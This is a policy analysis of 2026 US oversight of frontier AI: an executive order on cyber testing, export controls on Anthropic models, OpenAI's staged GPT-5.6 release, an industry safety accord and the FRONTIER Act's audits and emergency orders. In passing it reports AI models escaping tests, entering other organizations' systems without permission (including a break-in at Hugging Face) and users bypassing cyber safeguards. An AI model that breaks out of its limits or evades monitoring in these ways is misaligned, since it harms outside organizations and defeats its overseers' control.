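While Congress debated, the White House built its own system for overseeing the companies that train frontier models. President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 about testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. An earlier order, from December 2025, concerned state AI laws. Six companies signed a safety accord with Trump on September 29, and a White House task force agreed on the first deadlines with them on December 3. Officially, the system is voluntary. Any bill on frontier models would now have to replace it, write it into law or work alongside it.

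### The order of June 2

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computers. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. It also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate searches for software flaws and distribute patches quickly. It directed federal cyber officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate, and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

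Section 3, on the release of new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark for testing models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, including the White House's cyber and science advisers.

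If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers can exploit them. Under the order, that period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

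Like the Young-Kelly security bill, the order defines covered models by ability instead of training compute, so developers cannot be sure in advance which models it covers. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot check that the NSA treats every company alike. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.

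The order's most disputed clause, 3(c), provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but it does not stop them from restricting a model under some other law, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* described the clause too broadly, as forbidding agencies to impose such requirements, and a White House official later described it in much the same way. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers against Anthropic.

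### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR. PPC Land also attributes the delay to industry objections. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials disagreed for weeks about how restrictive the program should be and to what extent it should be mandatory.

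The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before its release to partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the two texts as otherwise nearly identical, and BGR writes that the only other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

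The shorter period matters to companies that compete with China. CAISI put China's GLM-5.2 about four months behind the American frontier in cyber ability. Delaying an American release by 90 days would use up about three-quarters of a lead that size, while a 30-day delay would use up a quarter. The delay would hurt national security less than it would hurt the company, because the government would have the model throughout.

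BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry. He said Sacks won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because the government still sets the standard for a covered model and still helps choose who gets it first. Cooksey also said the industry still feared that the voluntary system would become mandatory. Publicly, though, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, Fortune (2026) reported, and Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it with some criticism.

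### Restrictions on three models

On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). Export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship, and it disabled both models for everyone that night.

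According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government worried that users might be able to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for cyber tasks. The firm called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind. Researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other capable models, including its own older Claude Opus 4.8, could do the same. It also said the government had not given it a detailed written justification for the government's position.

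Two weeks later, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved organizations. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. By then, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

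While those controls were still in force, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. In OpenAI's own tests, though, the model's strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

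OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before it released the model to about 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. In practice, OpenAI sent officials the customers' names and they gave feedback. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. This sequence closely resembles the one in the June order, although agencies had not yet written the framework that the order called for.

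### Whether the government approves releases

The White House denies that it approved GPT-5.6. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) nonetheless described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model that the government had cleared for release through such a process.

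The denial is legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But a source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI also made its decision less than two weeks after Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models overnight. A company in that position could reasonably conclude that refusing would bring a similar directive, so a government request about the most capable models that summer worked much like a requirement.

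The evidence does not show a settled system of approval. Fable 5 was already on the market when Commerce acted, so that case was closer to a product recall. Officials did not permanently block a model in either case, and they intervened both times before the agencies had finished their framework. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on a personal blog (Goryachev, 2026), reports that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. If companies now know the steps and the maximum wait, officials may have less need to improvise. The real test would be a developer declining to take part, and none is known to have done so with a model this capable.

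Critics of the summer's interventions include people who dislike regulation. Dean Ball, who had called the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill a veto point on AI, argued that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan, who report both remarks, add that a system without published criteria or an appeal process would let the government favor some companies over others.

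That danger is real, because the government sent Anthropic a binding directive and OpenAI only a request, although their models were apparently similar in ability. The difference may have been justified, for example by the reported way around Fable's safeguards, but the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic could not easily have asked a court to examine that evidence, because the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual process for challenging an agency.

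Neither company objected to government review itself. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). OpenAI did not want customer-by-customer approval to become the "long-term default", because such approval kept the best tools from people who defend networks, but the company was working with officials on a repeatable process. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would go further and create a statutory license.

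Export controls are also a poor substitute for a general power over releases. They worked against Anthropic because its models ran on servers it controlled, so the company could switch off access in an evening. The rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published for anyone to download, and no directive could recall an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. To stop such a release, officials would have to act before the weights went online, and they might not learn of the release in time.

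### The accord of September 29

The White House then turned from cyberattacks to the wider problem of how companies control their models. Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch on September 29 to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Six of them signed a two-page accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company, xAI, is part of SpaceX.

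Trump also signed an order that day telling agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. It gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order placed no duties on AI companies. It cannot change the definition of artificial intelligence in existing statutes, which only Congress can amend.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control to which the accord commits the companies. First, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team must check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor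 or evaluator must do its own check. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the fixes.

These commitments cover more than the June order does. They apply during training, when OpenAI's models and others have escaped from tests, and they include biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks. The language about hacking probably reflects recent incidents at the signatory companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar ones.

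The design resembles the way American companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But federal law backs the financial checks. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a public company's auditor must register with an oversight board that inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Financial auditors also judge a company against published accounting rules. No comparable rules exist for AI safety, although the six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

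Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. Both train their own frontier models and sell those of other developers through their cloud services, so the accord leaves out two of the largest distributors. It also does not bind smaller or Chinese developers, and a company that develops its first frontier model next year would have no obligation to sign.

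Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Vance also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A company that broke its word might still be sued, either by the Federal Trade Commission over deceptive public promises or by shareholders over misleading statements. Either case would be hard to win, though, because a promise to have adequate controls leaves a lot of room to argue about what is adequate.

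### The SI Force and its deadlines

In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). During Trump's first term, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules on company accounts, so he would be familiar with an arrangement built on auditors and board committees.

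The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. In 2025, Michael took over the Pentagon's research and engineering office, Kupor became head of the federal personnel agency, and Ferguson became chair of the Federal Trade Commission. The group therefore has expertise in intelligence, defense, hiring and consumer protection.

The SI Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started its 120-day work period, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends around February 12, 2027. At its first meeting, the SI Force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers, to evaluate risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models. The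 third area could bring loss of control, which the June order left out, into federal policy.

The accord contained no dates, but on December 3 the companies met with the SI Force and agreed to the following deadlines, according to a White House statement cited in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment by each company | What it leaves open |
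|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and whether it can stop a project |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls themselves must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether different companies' standards will match |
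| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a problem |

Some of these steps are easy for the largest developers, which already have safety teams. Hiring an auditor is a bigger change, because an outsider with enough access can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not discuss. However, the deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards, so the auditor will at first have no minimum standards to audit against. Later, it may have only those that its client has written. The five commitments do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

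The dates are still useful because, by February, anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and whether its board committee has met. A company that misses a deadline will have to explain itself to the White House. If all six comply, opponents of legislation will have a better case that companies can police themselves, but if several do not, supporters of compulsory audits will have strong evidence for a bill.

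### Comparison with a statute

The White House has acted much faster than Congress. Trump signed the June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, despite the last-minute cancellation in May. Officials kept GPT-5.6 from general release for 13 days, whereas Senator Romney's 2024 bill would have allowed up to 90 days for a single review. A short restriction burdens a company less and gives it less reason to fight, but it also leaves testers less time to look for rare failures.

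The executive branch also has secret information that private auditors lack, including the NSA's knowledge of foreign cyberattacks, much of which could never appear in a public rule. But secret standards are hard to challenge, and the agencies need enough people to apply them. The June order relied partly on the US Tech Force, a hiring program that had brought in only ten employees by late May, according to Defense One.

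Another advantage is that the NSA can raise or lower its threshold as models improve, without waiting for Congress. But this flexibility could also allow favoritism. A company that has pleased the president might get a quick review while its rival gets a slow one, and there would be no published standard to show that officials had treated them differently. Even a company that opposes regulation therefore has some reason to prefer a statute with deadlines and a right of appeal.

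The White House system is weakest against a developer that does not cooperate. The June order sets no fine for releasing a covered model without showing it to the government, and the accord sets none for skipping an audit. Officials can threaten export controls or refuse to buy a company's products, but export controls can also cut off American users. When Commerce used them to keep Fable 5 from foreign attackers, American hospitals and banks that might have used it for defense lost access too.

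The system also has no protection from this president or the next. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it, and Trump could withdraw his own June order just as easily. The companies could abandon the accord without breaking any law. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into laws or regulations.

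## The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits like those promised in the September accord. It would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent danger, subject to fixed deadlines and eventual court review.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as one part of the Great American AI Act, the draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would also make CAISI permanent. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and covered jobs, schools, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. The sponsors released it on June 4, 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation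 bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

On July 23, the two sponsors introduced the frontier-model provisions in the U.S. House as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia joined them.

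The sponsors revised the bill substantially in the seven weeks after the June draft. That draft applied its main duties to every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, while the July bill sorts developers into three tiers and requires the most demanding reviews only for the top tier. The July bill also shortens the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license the auditors. The sponsors also narrowed the bill's preemption of state laws. Their largest addition was the emergency order, which does not appear in the Office of Lori Trahan's summary of the June draft.

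The July bill also drops the June draft's protection for employees who report violations of federal AI law, which would have provided reinstatement and double back pay for anyone a company punished. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, because any member of the public could confidentially report a serious safety incident to the Under Secretary. An engineer could use this channel to report a stolen model, but it does not cover an employer that lies to its auditor, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing the engineer.

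Trahan revised the bill again in late 2026. Obernolte had not joined the new version, so H.R. 9925 remains the text that both support.

### Which risks and which developers the bill covers

H.R. 9925 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

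Information does not count as public if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse its chatbot's advice on nerve agents by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

The words "single incident" exclude some serious harm. If an AI agent stole $50 million from each of 30 banks in unrelated attacks, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but no one attack would come near the threshold. Falling share prices also don't count as property damage, so a cyberattack that did $200 million of damage to a company's systems and reduced its market value by $5 billion would not meet the threshold.

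The bill's duties depend on a developer's size as well as its models. It covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. To measure size, the bill adds up the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties that start at this tier |
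|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

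A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a tier. A company with $3 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over the three years would therefore fall outside the top tier, although its spending was 50% above the tier's threshold. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire someone to check that it followed the framework, but no licensed verifier would judge whether the framework was adequate. A laboratory that spent $8 billion and had no revenue would not count as a large developer. If it also never released a model, its main duty would be to report incidents.

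Franklin argued in the Office of Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* that the tiers let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". The spending test already achieves this, since no small company spends $10 billion on AI, so the sponsors could drop the revenue test without burdening startups. The revenue test mostly helps developers with rich investors and few customers, whose models could be as dangerous as anyone else's.

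The definition of an affiliate also needs work. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a company could argue that its direct parent company is not an affiliate and that the parent's revenue does not count.

Officials could not correct thresholds that turned out to be too high. The Under Secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them or leave them unchanged. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in training efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. MIRI's estimate of the rate of improvement implies that two years after the bill became law, a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the compute.

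The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". That would be true only if dangerous models kept needing more computation to train. The one-way rule assures small companies that a future regulator cannot extend the law to them without Congress. It is also unlikely to exempt the leading developers, whose newest models will probably stay well above 10^26 operations. However, the law would miss companies that copy the leaders' abilities with less computation a year or two later.

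### Frameworks, compliance audits and incident reports

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework would cover how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, tests for those abilities, and then chooses whether to release the model or use it internally. It would also cover how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents.

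The company must then follow its published framework or face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. On its own, this rule would encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is hard to break. The bill therefore gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The rule's effect would depend heavily on how specific those requirements were.

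An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had complied. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, though the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

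This audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework. For example, a company might commit to testing each model's knowledge of biological weapons once a year but update the model every month. An auditor who found a record of the yearly test would have to report that the company had complied, even if a later update had given the model dangerous knowledge.

Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a report before or when they release a new model. The report would include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment made under a framework. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview might have qualified.

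Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents". These include theft of model weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the danger. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If someone were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

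OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have counted as a loss of control, a category that requires no minimum amount of damage. But OpenAI took about a week to discover the breach, so a report filed ten days after the event could still have been on time. The framework would have to explain how a company identifies incidents, and the Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements to insist on faster detection.

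Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Romney's 2024 bill had almost no rules on internal use. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so officials would learn about some dangers before the public could use the models.

### Licensed verifiers

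Developers in the top tier would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. Unlike a compliance auditor, an IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. It could also tell the developer to run the biology test on every update instead of once a year.

An applicant for a license would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up as models change. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

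An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The public would get a redacted copy, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. If the IVO discovered that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report the change. Outsiders would probably learn far more about American models from these reports than they now do from CAISI.

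The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to recommend every fix it can think of to protect its license. A developer that received a long list of recommendations might struggle to tell which few mattered.

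#### Who pays the verifier

The developer would choose and pay its IVO. The bill's rules for compliance audits ban tying fees to results, but its section on IVOs leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Even a fixed fee would put pressure on the IVO to satisfy the developer, because a dissatisfied developer could hire another IVO the next year.

Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, replies that the bill would hold developers and verifiers to a single public standard and let the government revoke the license of a verifier whose work fails in practice. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation adds that licensed verifiers can change their methods as models improve, whereas detailed technical standards in a statute would soon be out of date.

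King's point is persuasive, but competition alone will not produce honest audits. Credit-rating agencies competed for business before the 2008 financial crisis, and the government could withdraw their official recognition. The banks that created mortgage securities still chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the highest rating later failed. Revoking a license may also come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

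The sponsors could have the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer and collect the fee. IVOs could then still compete over methods, but not by offering lenient verdicts. The bill already lets the Under Secretary charge large developers for registration. As written, the bill relies instead on its conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, on whether IVOs are independent in practice.

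The bill also limits lawsuits against IVOs. A victim of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct had caused it. Without some protection, few organizations would take the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them and insurers might refuse to cover it. But the bill also makes IVOs immune from claims of ordinary carelessness, and the risk of such claims is one of the main reasons other professionals are careful. A cap on damages would have kept part of that incentive.

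#### The shortage of verifiers

An IVO needs people who can test a frontier model for biological, cyber and control risks, and most of those people work for AI companies or could earn more there. The bill would probably apply to at least six very large developers. If each needed a permanent team of 15 specialists, the IVOs would have to find at least 90 people who had the skills and no disqualifying ties to the industry. Research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, employ some people with these skills. The bill lets an IVO subcontract specialized work, as long as the IVO stays responsible for the result.

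The timetable partly allows for the shortage. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by August 28. If the first license then took three months, developers would have until late November 2028 to hire an IVO, almost 21 months after enactment. The first report could follow as much as six months later.

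The duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a license, but a single small IVO qualifying would start the countdown to the deadline for every developer at once. AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. It would also make sense to tie the deadline to the total capacity of licensed IVOs.

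### Weighing a model's benefits against its risk

IVOs would have to decide whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". H.R. 9925 defines this as enough protection to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

In the simplest reading, a model passes if *B* > *p* × *H*, where *B* is the value of its benefits, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. US agencies commonly value a life saved at about $13 million when they assess regulations, so the harm would be $13 trillion. The expected harm is 1 percent of that, or $130 billion, so the model fails. If better safeguards cut the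 probability to 0.1 percent, the expected harm falls to $13 billion and the model passes.

Many people would find that second result alarming, since the model would still have a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people. The test also becomes easier to pass as a model becomes more useful. With $200 billion in benefits, the same model would pass even with the original 1 percent chance. The people who benefit might not be the ones at risk, and the bill does not tell IVOs to consider this.

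The same arithmetic sets an extremely strict standard for the worst outcomes. At $13 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost about $104 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would therefore outweigh $100 billion in benefits, and no test can establish a probability that small.

Two competent IVOs could therefore study the same model, estimate the danger at 0.1 percent and 1 percent, and reach opposite verdicts. A developer would prefer the IVO with the lower estimate. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only its improvement over models people already have. An update that is 5 percent better might be worth $20 billion by the first method and $1 billion by the second.

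The comparison has advantages over a flat ban on dangerous abilities. It lets an IVO approve a model that can find software flaws if defenders would gain more from it than attackers, and it requires stronger safeguards as the possible harm grows. The Under Secretary could make verdicts more consistent by publishing standard assumptions, including the value assigned to a life and the highest probability of mass death that any benefit could justify.

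A larger problem is that the bill never expressly requires a developer to pass the audit. A very large developer must hire an IVO, give it access and respond to its report. If the IVO recommends a fix, the developer can reply that it will do nothing. The IVO would then judge the reply inadequate, the Under Secretary would receive that opinion, and the public would see a redacted account. The bill fines developers that withhold records or fail to reply, but not those whose safeguards fall short of the benchmark.

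The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might close part of this gap if they obliged companies to follow an IVO's advice, though a developer would probably challenge such a rule in court. Bad publicity and the loss of cautious customers would also pressure a company with a poor report, but these pressures are weakest when the company is racing a competitor. Trahan's later version also lacks a binding safety standard.

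### An emergency order, day by day

The government could force a developer to act when the danger was imminent. Suppose an IVO discovers that users can easily get past a new model's safeguards and that the model is helping one of them make a pathogen. The case could then proceed as follows, where day 0 is the day the IVO reaches its conclusion.

| Day | Event | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|---|
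| 3 | The IVO refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after its conclusion |
| 4 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | None |
| 7 | Congress receives a copy | 3 days after the order |
| 14 | The developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 44 | The Secretary rules on the developer's objections | 30 days after the application |
| 46 | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses on day 49, which is 45 days after service |
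| 47 | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington | The court must set a schedule within 10 days |
| 136 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue |

The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. In this case, the Secretary could explain in writing that there was no time for that and act immediately. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgment that the danger is imminent. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and each 90-day renewal needs a new finding. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

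At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary, who issued the order, would also run the hearing and judge the order, or pick an officer to do so. A court could not review the provisional order until a final order replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A judge could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and the losing side could appeal. The model would normally stay suspended in the meantime.

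If the order proved to be a false alarm, a developer that earned $10 billion a year from the suspended model would lose about $1.2 billion over 45 days, and the bill offers no compensation. A 45-day suspension is still reasonable when the alternative might be a mass killing, especially since the Secretary could not repeat a provisional order on the same facts. The developer could also apply to end the order early, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. An independent hearing officer would make the process fairer without slowing it down.

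A developer that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day for one continuing violation, or up to $300 million over 30 days. The developer in the last example would earn about $820 million from its model in the same period, so the fine alone might not stop it. The threat of prison might, because anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed others to, could be imprisoned for up to ten years. A judge would also have to order compliance once the government showed a violation.

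The Secretary could act without an IVO's referral and against a frontier developer of any size. An order could cover training and internal use as well as public release, so officials could have halted a test like OpenAI's in July if they had known about it in time. An order could also be narrow, such as one limiting a model to vetted customers until the developer repaired the model's safeguards. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its answers.

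Like export controls, an order could not recall an open-weight model. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

#### A replacement for improvised restrictions

The emergency provisions would also be the only legal means for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block an attempt to do so by other means.

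The Commerce Department's export directive against Anthropic in June, issued without a hearing, shows why a company might want this. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, wrote in its commentary on the June draft that officials had to improvise with legal powers not designed for frontier AI. It called the lack of due process a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. Trahan later described the existing federal approach as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

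Under H.R. 9925, Anthropic could have demanded the evidence within ten days and received a decision within another 30. That could have taken longer than the 18 days Commerce's controls lasted. The main gain would have been a written record that a court and Congress could examine. The bill applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for a restriction, so officials might avoid the new procedure by giving another reason, such as ordinary export policy. A company might find it hard to prove that the officials' real reason was different.

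The bill also puts a lot of trust in the Secretary, who could ignore an IVO's referral without explaining why. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who receives the reports and licenses the IVOs, while Romney's bill would have given its office a Senate-confirmed head. A Secretary determined to protect American AI companies could leave the emergency power unused. Requiring a written answer to every referral, with a copy to Congress, would make that harder to do quietly.

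### Support and prospects

Several groups that had criticized the June draft supported the July bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Lori Trahan. Bullock still saw flaws and expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for applying to only a handful of companies. Dean Ball, from the same think tank, had attacked the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so the FRONTIER Act's design appeals to at least some people who distrust regulation.

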